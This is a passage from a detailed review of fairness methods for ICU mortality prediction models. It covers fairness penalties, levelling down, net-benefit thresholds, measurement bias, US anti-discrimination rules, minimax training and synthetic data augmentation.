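The sensitivities above come from a model that Al Noman and colleagues had already tried to make fairer. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays, then replaced its final layer with a small new network and froze the rest. They trained the new network on a sample with equal numbers of patients from each of the 30 groups, which they made by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. If the training data had the same proportions as the test data, the smallest group had fewer than 40 patients, and they trained the new network on only about 6% of the stays.

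The median FPR fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from about 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, while sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher. The FPR gap between the two groups narrowed from about eight points to five. But the FPR fell by roughly a quarter in both groups, and a slightly higher threshold might do the same. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of balancing the groups from the effect of generally lower scores.

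Reweighting, which gives some training patients more influence on the loss than others, had a much larger effect. It pushed the FPR close to zero in every group, which left almost no room for an FPR gap. A hospital that compared models only on false alarms would therefore choose this one, even though it misses most deaths. Its median sensitivity was between about 15% and 45% across the ethnicity groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other corrections.

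The hospital would not have noticed the missed deaths from accuracy or AUROC, because both remained high. The high AUROC suggests that the reweighted model still ranked patients well, but that its scores had become too low for the 50% threshold. A lower threshold might correctly predict many of the missed deaths, but it would raise the FPR again and perhaps widen the FPR gaps.

### How a gender correction can change ethnicity gaps

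*Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction*, a preprint by Yoon and Kwak (2026), targeted race and gender separately in mortality models on MIMIC-IV. According to Al Noman and colleagues, who cite the preprint, interventions on one attribute also affected the other, and the conclusions depended on the metric. "Asymmetric" in the title implies that correcting for gender affects ethnicity gaps differently from how correcting for ethnicity affects gender gaps.

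Al Noman and colleagues don't report the size of these effects, but the make-up of the groups is enough to produce some asymmetry. *Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) breaks down 160,016 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV by gender and ethnicity. Women made 66% of the visits by Black patients and 52% of those by White patients. If a gender correction raised every woman's score by 5 points, the average would rise by 3.3 points for Black patients and 2.6 for White patients, shifting the difference between the two averages by about 0.7 points.

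Black patients accounted for 30% of women's visits and 21% of men's, so raising every Black patient's score by 5 points would also shift the difference between women and men by about 0.4 points. Either shift could narrow or widen a gap, depending on which group had the higher scores to begin with.

These side effects are small. A penalty could have larger side effects because it retrains the whole model instead of adding a constant to some patients' scores, so a team that penalises only gender should still measure ethnicity gaps before and after.

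### Separate and combined corrections for emergency admissions

Lett and colleagues tested directly whether it is better to correct for gender and ethnicity separately or for their combinations. Their models predict, soon after a patient arrives in the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit the patient, which would let staff look for a bed earlier. The data were the MIMIC-IV visits and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

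In MIMIC-IV, the hospital admitted 11% of Black women, 18% of Black men, 36% of White women and 42% of White men. The team compared an uncorrected model with models corrected for gender alone, for ethnicity alone, for both separately, and for combinations of the two. It ran each version on 100 different random splits of the data.

One of the two correction methods, multicalibration, adjusts a finished model's scores until predicted and actual rates nearly match within each sufficiently large group. The other searches for training weights that give good overall accuracy and a low false negative rate (FNR) in the worst-served group. Neither is a fairness penalty of the usual kind.

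Correcting for combinations of gender and ethnicity reduced calibration error across the combined groups more than correcting for the two separately. The reduction was 21.2% rather than 10.6% in the MIMIC-IV data, and 27.2% rather than 22.7% at the children's hospital. Correcting for ethnicity alone helped the combined groups more than correcting for gender alone.

The advantage for missed admissions was much smaller. On MIMIC-IV, the combined correction lowered false negative rates by 11% compared with no correction, and by 3.5% compared with separate corrections. The rates were roughly 10% to 18%, so a 3.5% relative reduction is about half a percentage point. This smaller reduction was statistically significant, but the test compared 100 random splits of the same visits, so it shows that the result is repeatable on these patients but not that it holds for new ones.

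The corrections lowered performance only slightly. The AUROC was 0.85 for nearly every MIMIC-IV model and 0.84 for the one with a combined FNR correction. At the children's hospital, the same correction lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64.

When the team required very close calibration or included very small groups, the corrections improved calibration on the training data, but the improvement did not fully carry over to the test data. For some models, strict settings made calibration worse in the combined groups.

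This success would be much harder to repeat for deaths on MIMIC-III. Nearly 30% of the emergency visits ended in admission, so even the smallest combined group, American Indian and Alaska Native men, had 82 admissions in 170 visits. For their main results, Lett and colleagues corrected groups that made up at least 0.1% of the cohort. Pfohl and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort had 26,170 patients, so a group at that minimum would have 26 patients, of whom two or three would have died.

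The same shortage would affect a training penalty on combined groups in every batch. If Black women account for about 4% of deaths, roughly six in ten of the 128-patient batches that Pfohl and colleagues used would contain no Black woman who died, and most of the others would contain only one.

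## Does a model with smaller gaps serve patients better?

A model with smaller gaps often doesn't serve patients better. A fairness penalty changes predictions, but patients gain or lose only through the care that follows. A gap in missed deaths can close because the model predicts more of the deaths in the worse-served group, or because it misses more deaths in the other group. If staff can act on every patient above a risk threshold, calibrated scores and a threshold based on the harms and benefits of acting will usually serve each group at least as well as equal error rates. The case for equal error rates is stronger when patients compete for scarce help, provided that the recorded outcome is a good measure of need, but death in intensive care is a doubtful measure.

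### One score, three uses

The penalty experiments on MIMIC-III used old records, so they measured changes in predictions and not in care. The harm from a wrong prediction depends on what staff do with the score:

| What a high score leads to | Patient would survive, but the model flags them | Patient will die, but the model does not flag them |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority for a scarce ventilator | May die for lack of a ventilator | Uses a ventilator that could have saved someone else |
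| A visit from a review team | Gets an unneeded visit, perhaps some unneeded tests | May deteriorate without anyone noticing in time |
| A talk about ending treatment | May lose treatment that was going to work | May go through invasive treatment they would have refused |

This is why, in the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, men have the stronger complaint when the model is used for a review team, and women when it is used for ventilators. A penalty that adds the FNR and FPR gaps, as in the checklist of Makhija and colleagues, gives them equal weight, which is unlikely to be right for any of the three uses.

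Talks about ending treatment can also distort the measured false positive rate. If the family of a patient wrongly flagged as likely to die agrees to stop treatment, the patient dies and the false positive is recorded as a correct prediction. The measured rate would then fall fastest in whichever group agrees most often, and a hospital could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

Bakumenko and colleagues imagine one dashboard threshold that might lead to either closer monitoring or a conversation about the goals of care. A single threshold seems unwise because a false positive harms the patient very differently in the two cases.

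### Levelling down

Suppose a model decides whom a review team visits, and 100 Black and 100 White patients will die without a visit.

| Model | Deaths flagged, Black patients | Deaths flagged, White patients | Gap (points) | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Flags more borderline Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 | 150 |
| Also flags fewer borderline White patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |

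The second model finds ten more dying Black patients than the original, but also raises some extra false alarms. The third model removes the remaining gap by missing ten more White patients, without helping any more Black patients, which is called levelling down. The third model is the best of the three by equal opportunity, although it finds no more dying patients than the original.

The example follows one about lung cancer screening by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They trace the problem to the common fairness criteria, which require equal rates across groups but don't specify what those rates should be. A model satisfies equal opportunity if it correctly predicts 80% of deaths in both groups, or 10%, or none. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and changing the least certain predictions reduces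 accuracy least.

At a threshold of 50%, removing the flag from a patient with a 52% risk lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.04, while flagging a patient with a 35% risk lowers it by 0.30. Once the worse-served group has no borderline patients left to flag, removing flags from the other group therefore closes the gap with less loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that, for a well-calibrated classifier, changing predictions in both groups in this way preserves the most accuracy.

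They also ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. Both toolkits narrowed the gaps by raising the rate for one group and lowering it for the other. Reporting only the size of the gap hides these changes. An earlier computer vision study they discuss found that most fairness methods lowered average recall in every group. The clinical penalties that Pfohl and colleagues tested in 2020 also often harmed every group.

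The ethical objection to levelling down is that it harms some patients in order to shrink a measured gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people it harms and distracts from remedies such as better data and access to care. It also conflicts with many theories of justice, including those giving priority to the worst off and those requiring that everyone have enough. They would still use gaps as a warning sign, but would train models to reach a minimum acceptable rate in every group.

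This objection is convincing when the review team has time to spare. It is weaker when the team can make only 20 visits a day, because removing a White patient's flag may free a visit for a Black patient. Such redistribution needs a different argument for or against it. The objection also assumes that a flag helps the patient, which is false when a flag lowers the patient's priority for a ventilator.

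### Choosing a threshold from harms and benefits

Net benefit makes the value of a flag explicit. Let B be the good done by flagging a patient who would die, and H the harm done by flagging one who would survive. Flagging a patient with risk p is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which means that the risk must exceed

t = H / (H + B)

This is the best threshold for a calibrated model. It also sets the weight of a false positive, because H/B = t/(1 − t). For N patients,

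net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

If a needless review in the imaginary ward does a twelfth as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold is 1/13, or 7.7%.

| Patients reviewed | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of 30% or more | 8 | 12 | 0.070 |
| Score of 7.7% or more | 10 | 30 | 0.075 |
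| Everyone | 13 | 87 | 0.058 |

Reviewing patients above 7.7% is best, as the formula predicts. For a talk about ending treatment, the harm of a mistaken talk might be four times the benefit of a justified one, which gives a threshold of 80%. Nobody in the ward has a score that high. If staff held the talk with the 20 patients who scored 40%, the net benefit would be −0.40. A model with the same scores and the same gaps can be useful for one purpose and dangerous for another.

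At the 7.7% threshold, the model catches 5 of the 6 deaths among women and 5 of the 7 among men, an error-rate gap of 11.9 points. There are two simple ways to close it:

- Catch more deaths among men. The team would have to review about 17 of the 40 men with a score of 5%, which would catch 0.8 more deaths on average and add 16 false alarms. Men's net benefit would fall from 0.063 to 0.054.
- Catch fewer deaths among women. The team would stop reviewing about seven of the ten women with a score of 10%. Women's net benefit would fall from 0.094 to 0.089.

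Either way, one group loses and the other gains nothing. The scores are calibrated for both genders, so 7.7% was already the best threshold for each. Catching fewer deaths among women does less damage overall than the alternative, so an optimiser that maximised net benefit under a limit on the gap would level down.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the general argument that one threshold is best for everybody if a model is calibrated in every group and a given risk implies the same harms and benefits in each. Error rates will still differ wherever the groups' risks differ. Narrowing the gaps in error rates means acting on patients whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit, or failing to help patients who should have been helped.

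The team tested this on insurance claims from people aged 40 to 75. Their models predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and they used the 7.5% and 20% thresholds from US guidelines on statins. They compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, penalties on differences between groups in AUROC or prediction loss, and training that concentrates on the worst-served group. No alternative consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training, and none did so for any group once the team adjusted the thresholds to allow for poor calibration.

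As the weight λ on the equalised-odds penalty rose, the groups' error rates moved closer together, as intended, but AUROC fell in every group. At high weights the scores bunched around the average risk, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. Net benefit fell clearly, mostly because of this miscalibration rather than poorer ranking. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then differed at least about as much as they had without a penalty. So the penalty had equalised error rates largely by making patients' treatment depend on the wrong threshold.

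*Designing equitable algorithms* gives a related example from diabetes screening, where risk differs by ethnicity. According to the paper, leaving race and ethnicity out of the model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, while about 9% of White patients would be screened even though they could expect more harm than good. The damage comes from poor calibration within groups, which a comparison of error rates might not reveal.

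This may not carry over fully to intensive care. The team could assume that statins cut everyone's ten-year risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, so people at higher risk gain more. In intensive care, a patient with a 95% risk of death may be beyond help while one with a 40% risk is not, so a review may not help most where risk is highest. A hospital would need to know how much a review helps at each level of risk, which it can't learn from mortality records alone.

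*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and trying to raise the lowest. When limited staff time forces the threshold above its best value, the hospital may have to choose between the highest total net benefit and a better result for the worst-off group.

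This choice can reduce the total expected benefit to patients. If the ward's team could review only 20 patients, it would visit those with a score of 40%, and men would have the lower net benefit. Moving one visit from a woman with a score of 40% to a man with a score of 10% would lose 14 times as much expected benefit as it gained. Men's net benefit is also lower partly because their death rate is lower. Even a perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.117 for men and 0.150 for women, so unequal net benefit isn't by itself evidence of unfairness.

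Net benefit could also replace the usual prediction loss. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth version of net benefit that a model can be trained on directly. Training this way targets the decision at a particular threshold, so a hospital that wanted to use the model both for reviews and for talks about ending treatment would presumably need to train it twice.

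### What a penalty cannot detect

Net benefit, error rates and fairness penalties are all calculated as if the recorded data were correct. Pfohl and colleagues warned in their 2020 conference poster that fairness criteria cannot reveal or correct a badly chosen prediction target, measurement errors, or an intervention that helps some groups more than others. All three problems are plausible in intensive care.

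Many patients in intensive care die after staff and family decide to withhold or stop treatment. The usual outcome on MIMIC-III, death in hospital, does not distinguish these deaths from deaths despite full treatment. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill. In each, eight patients die regardless of treatment, and four more have an even chance of survival if treatment continues. If all four families in one group choose comfort care and all four in the other continue treatment, about 12 patients die in the first group and 10 in the second. A well-calibrated model would give the first group higher risk scores on average. A demographic parity penalty would push the two groups' scores together, whether the difference came from treatment decisions or from the first group being sicker.

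Discharge to a hospice causes the opposite error. A patient who leaves for a hospice and dies the next day counts as a hospital survivor. If one group uses hospices more, its recorded death rate will be too low, and a model that correctly predicted those deaths will appear to have a high false positive rate for that group.

Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite evidence that the devices overestimated oxygen levels in patients from ethnic minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed treatment for patients with darker skin. The checklist of Makhija and colleagues uses oxygen saturation as one of its inputs.

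A Black patient and a White patient could both have an oxygen reading of 94% when their true levels are 88% and 93%. A model given only the reading would score them the same. If ethnicity is also an input, the model may learn to raise the scores of Black patients in general, but it still can't identify which patients' readings are wrong. A demographic parity penalty could undo this partial correction. The error may also have contributed to deaths in the data, if falsely high readings led staff to give too little oxygen.

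Arterial blood tests measure oxygen more directly, and MIMIC-III includes them for many patients. Comparing them with oximeter readings taken at nearly the same time would be a better way to look for this problem than comparing error rates. But MIMIC-III does not record skin tone, so the comparison would have to use ethnicity as a rough substitute.

A patient who couldn't see a doctor for months may arrive in intensive care with a more advanced illness. A high risk score is then accurate, and it helps the patient if staff respond by sending a review team. If the score lowers the patient's priority for a ventilator, it adds to the harm from the missed care. The fairness penalty is the same in both cases, because its formula doesn't include why the patient became so ill or how staff use the score.

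*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from other parts of medicine. A widely used American algorithm chose people for preventive programmes by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had lower costs than others with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm treated them as healthier. Its developers fixed this by changing what it predicted. The other algorithm estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, and its estimates were lower for Black and Hispanic women. This steered more of them towards another caesarean, although the difference in outcomes probably came from income, education and insurance. Researchers removed race from the algorithm in 2021. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that such decisions can create a feedback loop by shaping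 the data used to train later models.

The two cases call for different remedies, and the second seems to support the opposite conclusion from the diabetes example, where removing ethnicity did harm. In each case someone had to find out why the groups differed before choosing a remedy, because the reason could not be inferred from the size of the gap.

Women have less muscle than men on average, so they produce less creatinine, the waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function. The same creatinine level often means worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. A checklist with one cut-off for everyone could therefore miss kidney failure in women, which might show up as an FNR gap. A penalty could then narrow the gap by making some unrelated item easier for women to meet, or harder for men, whereas a separate creatinine cut-off for women would address the cause.

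### The case for equal error rates

None of this addresses the complaint of a patient who needed help, did not get it, and would have been more likely to get it if they had belonged to another group. Calibration, which makes a predicted 30% risk mean 30% in every group, does little for this patient.

*Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) develops this complaint from John Rawls's philosophy. Rawls held that people should have equal chances to succeed whatever their background, and that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. When care is scarce, the principle of equal chances suggests that patients with similar needs should have similar chances of being correctly prioritised. Equalised odds expresses this directly, whereas demographic parity ignores differences in need. Calibration does not ensure that the model ranks the patients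 who most need help first.

A model can be well calibrated and still detect deaths very poorly. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die in each of two groups. In group A, the model gives everyone a risk of 10%. In group B, it gives ten patients a risk of 60%, six of whom die, and the other 90 a risk of 4.4%, four of whom die. Both groups' scores are perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 30%, the model detects six of the ten deaths in group B and none in group A, so group A gets no benefit from it. A hospital could produce this result deliberately by ignoring group A's blood tests. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can mislead when a model predicts poorly for some groups.

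The June 2026 paper measures a related problem with a cross-group version of the C-index. For pairs in which a man died before a woman, for example, this is the share in which the model gave the man the higher risk. The team fitted a standard survival model to 7,874 people aged 50 or over in Minnesota. The model ranked 80% of pairs correctly when the man died first, but only 43% when the woman died first, which is worse than chance. When the team left sex out of the model, the figures were 64% and 63%, and ranking among men and among women hardly changed.

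The paper also tests PREVENT, which predicts heart disease risk with separate equations for women and men, on about 20,000 patients. PREVENT ranked women against other women more accurately (0.825) than men against other men (0.745). In pairs of one woman and one man, it was right 81.5% of the time when the man fell ill first, but 75.5% when the woman did. If a clinic used these scores to choose a limited number of patients, women could lose places to men even though PREVENT ranks women more accurately within their own group.

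These results are a good reason to check cross-group ranking wherever patients compete for care, but they don't show that equal rankings would be better for patients. If men generally die earlier, even the best possible model will tend to place men first, and it will more often misrank pairs in which the woman dies first. *Towards Fair Predictions* acknowledges that raising one group's predicted risk improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other. It also accepts that calibration, error rates at a threshold or clinical utility may matter more when care is not rationed.

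Death is an imperfect measure of need, because some patients who died were beyond help and some survivors lived only because they received a great deal of it. Equalising detection among those who died would therefore not give equal chances to patients who could have benefited equally. Some deaths are also harder to predict than others. If sudden events, such as a clot in the lung, cause a larger share of deaths in one group, a model may miss more of that group's deaths even when it uses every patient's data equally well.

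The Rawlsian argument is strongest when a treatment is scarce and clearly helps, and the outcome measures need well. A ranked list for a busy review team comes fairly close to this case, but ventilator rationing needs a measure of who would survive because of the ventilator. Even for the review team, the argument does not justify every way of equalising errors. In the example of groups A and B, no penalty can identify the dying patients in group A, because their scores contain no information about who will die. It can only narrow the gap by making the model miss more dying patients in group B. A large gap is a good reason to look for better measurements, or to stop using the model for group A until someone finds them. Stanford HAI advises keeping a clinician involved in decisions, and similarly says it may be right not to use a model that fails to promote health equity.

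### US rules on clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes, and a 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's summary, says the term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, so a mortality score used in care would probably count. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, including by making reasonable efforts to identify such tools, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes future enforcement as uncertain. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that a court voided only the rule's provisions on gender identity, so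 the duty on decision tools remains in force. In July 2026 the US health department, HHS, ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under Title VI, a separate civil rights law on race, colour and national origin, but it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The Section 1557 rule does not require equal error rates or a fairness penalty, and it remains unclear how regulators would treat an unintended racial gap in a model's errors under Section 1557.

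## Do other methods reduce the gaps at a lower cost?

Other methods can reduce some gaps with smaller drawbacks than a fairness penalty, but none has clearly equalised error rates on intensive-care data without making predictions worse for some patients. Correcting calibration has the smallest drawbacks, although it leaves error rates unequal. Training for the worst-served group has not outperformed ordinary training at predicting intensive-care deaths, and extra data help some groups but harm others. In one recent result, the gap between men and women in deaths missed by a language model almost disappeared, partly because the model missed more deaths among women.

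### Separate thresholds and random flags

A hospital can leave the mortality model unchanged and change only the rule for turning scores into flags. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a method for achieving equalised odds this way. It picks a true positive rate and a false positive rate that every group's ROC curve allows, then gives each group its own threshold to produce those rates. If no single threshold produces them for a group, the method chooses between two at random for each patient in that group.

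In the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, both genders can reach a true positive rate of 61.3% and a false positive rate of 16.2%. Staff would achieve this by flagging a random 92% of the women with a score of 40%, every man with a score of 40%, and a random 29% of the men with a score of 10%. Overall performance drops only slightly, since the expected number of deaths caught stays at about eight and false alarms rise from 12 to 14. But a woman with a 40% risk could miss a review by chance while a man with a 10% risk gets one.

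Finer scores would reduce the need for random draws, but would not remove it if the model predicts one group's deaths better at every threshold.

In *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020) tested this adjustment on the 48-hour benchmark with a network for the 17 clinical variables, another for the clinical notes, and a combination of the two. The adjustment generally lowered AUROC as well as narrowing the gaps in both error rates. They describe "a major cost in performance" in the mortality example they plot, which compares patients by type of insurance. For the network without notes, the adjustment widened the gap in true positive rates. The team lists small groups and rare deaths as limitations. The test set had only 60 Asian patients, of whom about seven would have died at the overall rate.

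Part of the loss may come from the team's decision to adjust yes-or-no flags, which cannot rank one flagged patient above another. For the benchmark network in *Peeking into a black box*, replacing the scores with flags at a 50% threshold would lower the AUROC from 0.861 to about 0.62 before any fairness adjustment. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that adjusting the scores instead reduces the loss but also the gain in fairness.

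The team also tried a method that doesn't require knowing any patient's group. The notes model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they removed the part of those numbers that separates words such as "he" and "she", or "black" and "caucasian". For mortality, this lowered the notes model's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.790 and the combined model's from 0.886 to 0.870. In the insurance example, it narrowed the gap among survivors but slightly widened the gap among patients who died.

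### Training for the worst-served group

Minimax training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Unlike a fairness penalty, it gains nothing by making predictions worse for a group that the model already serves well. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add the condition that no other model of the same type could improve one group's predictions without worsening another's. Their algorithm works as follows:

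1. Train a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses.
2. Find the groups whose loss is no better than the lowest worst-group loss reached so far.
3. Shift some weight towards those groups and train again.
4. Repeat, and keep the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

The finished model does not need a patient's group as an input. Martinez and colleagues show that a model with exactly equal losses cannot be better for any group than the minimax model. They also show that one model can be best for every group if the group can be inferred from the records, or if knowing it would not improve the predictions. Even then, some inequality may remain if deaths in one group are inherently harder to predict.

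One study tested minimax training on MIMIC-III notes. Its eight groups combined age, ethnicity (White or non-White) and whether the patient died, but not gender. The method therefore treated patients who died as groups to protect. It raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 19.0% to 72.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%.

*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) presents an earlier version of the method, with similar totals and a breakdown by group. For patients who died, accuracy is the share the model flagged, and for survivors it is the share the model did not flag. The last column adds the adjustment from Hardt's team, applied by age and ethnicity.

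| Patients | Share of all | Ordinary training | Fairer training | Fairer training, then adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, under 55, non-White | 0.4% | 23.4% | 78.6% | 74.1% |
| Died, under 55, White | 0.9% | 32.6% | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Died, over 55, non-White | 1.8% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| Died, over 55, White | 8.3% | 23.4% | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Survived, under 55, non-White | 5.7% | 99.1% | 83.4% | 71.6% |
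| Survived, under 55, White | 13.3% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| Survived, over 55, non-White | 12.9% | 97.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Survived, over 55, White | 56.7% | 97.9% | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 89.5% | 75.7% | 71.9% |

Nearly all of the original inequality was between patients who died and those who survived. Per 1,000 patients, the ordinary model flagged about 27 of the 114 who died and 17 survivors, while the fairer model flagged about 84 who died and 213 survivors. The fairer model therefore adds about 57 correct flags and 195 false ones, which is worthwhile if a hospital would want to act on any risk of death above roughly 23%.

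A lower threshold on the ordinary model might have achieved much the same. The notes model of Chen, Johansson and Sontag had an AUROC of 0.81. If its scores for deaths and for survivors followed bell curves of equal width, one threshold would correctly classify about 73% of each.

The experiment is not very informative about ethnicity. Averaged over the age groups, the ordinary model caught 24.3% of deaths among White patients and 21.8% among non-White patients. The fairer model narrowed that gap from 2.5 points to 0.7, but the gap in false positive rates grew from about 0.1 to 1.2 points. Both changes were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

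The final adjustment cut the largest gap from 17.1 to 13.1 points by levelling down. Accuracy fell in all eight groups, and it fell most among the younger survivors. Martinez and colleagues recommend starting from the fairer model and adding the adjustment only if policy requires a smaller gap.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran a much broader test. They predicted hospital deaths for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, and three outcomes for 212,140 patients at Stanford. Ordinary training on all patients competed with four alternatives:

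- A separate model for each group.
- Training batches with equal numbers from each group.
- Ordinary or balanced training, but keeping the version with the best result for the worst-served group.
- Distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight during training to groups with poor results.

The last of these resembles minimax training. A model that predicts the group's death rate for every patient has a loss of 0.325 if 10% of the group die and 0.199 if 5% do. The group with more deaths can therefore look worse served even when the model is equally uninformative about both groups. The team also tested versions that subtract this baseline loss or use AUROC to decide which group is worst served.

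For predicting deaths in both intensive-care databases, ordinary training did best overall, for the worst-served group, and for each group separately. Other methods did better in only a few cases, all at Stanford. For example, balanced batches lowered calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.0030 in the model of hospital deaths. Some estimates for small MIMIC-III groups were very uncertain, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

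The two teams' results are compatible. Martinez's team treated patients who died as a separate group and measured accuracy from yes-or-no predictions, so a model could improve its accuracy for that group by flagging more people as likely to die. Pfohl's team grouped patients only by age, sex and ethnicity, and used measures that do not depend on a threshold. Flagging more people could not raise a model's scores on those measures, and emphasising the worst-served group did not improve predictions for it. Pfohl's team concludes that improvement may need more data or less noisy measurements.

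### More data and synthetic patients

A team that can't get more data from its own hospital may add data from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this on 12 eICU hospitals in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first. At one hospital, all the additions improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for "Other" patients.

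Choosing a hospital with more patients from the target group, or the one whose patients in that group looked most similar, did not reliably help. Mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome, was a better guide. Its link to error is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 5% of a group when 15% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group.

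The team also recalibrated the models on 200 more patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choices of added hospital.

| Group | Best, not recalibrated | Best, recalibrated | Median, not recalibrated | Median, recalibrated | Worst, not recalibrated | Worst, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
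| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with recalibration gives the best results and also improves the worst ones. In their table, however, the worst result improved after recalibration for White patients but got worse for the other two groups.

Chance probably accounts for much of the range between best and worst. At one of the hospitals, a test set of 400 would include about 18 Black patients, so one changed prediction would move accuracy for that group by more than five points. The best of several noisy results will look good even if no hospital's data help.

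The team repeated the experiment for hospital deaths in MIMIC-IV, treating emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent data raised accuracy by 1.6 points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 for Black patients, but the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients. Among emergency patients, where the groups are much larger, extra emergency data raised accuracy by 0.8 points for White patients and 2.0 for "Other" patients, and lowered it by 1.0 for Black patients. The reported overall gain was only 0.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with gains of at least 0.8 in groups that make up 84% of the patients.

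If no suitable real patients are available, a team can give existing ones more weight or invent new ones. Upweighting multiplies each patient's loss by

total patients / (number of groups × patients in this group)

so that every group counts equally. In the MIMIC-III cohort from Pfohl's 2020 experiment, a White patient would count 0.71 times and an "Other" patient 1.71 times. (Reweighting for fairness can also go badly wrong at a fixed threshold, as the lost sensitivity in the experiment of Al Noman and colleagues showed.)

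*Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* describes FairPlay, which adds synthetic patient records to the training data. A language model learns the patterns in real records, both in general and for particular groups and outcomes. It then generates records for the rare combinations until the data are balanced. The mortality model needs no changes. The paper reports improvements in F1 of up to 21% for mortality prediction, though that figure is the best result rather than a typical one. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a patient, so some of the gain could come from higher risk scores that put more patients above it.

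Fully balancing the data would require many synthetic records of deaths. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) analyses the case of two groups and two outcomes, where synthetic records bring each of the four combinations up to the size of the largest. In the same MIMIC-III cohort, the largest combination is about 16,900 White survivors and the smallest is about 810 "Other" patients who died, so the generator would have to create about 20 deaths for every real one in that group.

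The paper proves that perfect synthetic data would have the same effect as reweighting if the real data were unlimited. An imperfect generator adds its own errors. In practice, synthetic records may still help by filling sparse regions of the data, particularly if the generator was trained on other sources, but they cannot add information about these patients that is missing from both the real records and those sources.

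Balancing outcomes also inflates predicted risk. If half the training patients die when about 10% do on the ward, a patient with a true risk of 10% will get a score near 50% unless the team corrects it. Synthetic data generators can also reproduce or worsen the imbalance they are meant to fix. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, a synthetic version of MIMIC-III contained far too few patients who died and misrepresented several ethnicity groups. The errors were among the clearest for Black women aged 66 to 80 who died.

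Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, compared upweighting, repeated sampling of small groups and two kinds of synthetic data. In simulations, all four methods only added noise when the link between records and outcomes was the same in both groups. When the link differed, most of them improved AUROC for the smaller group, though a neural network generator helped much less. The simulations suggest that giving one group more weight achieves little if, for example, creatinine predicts death equally well for everyone.

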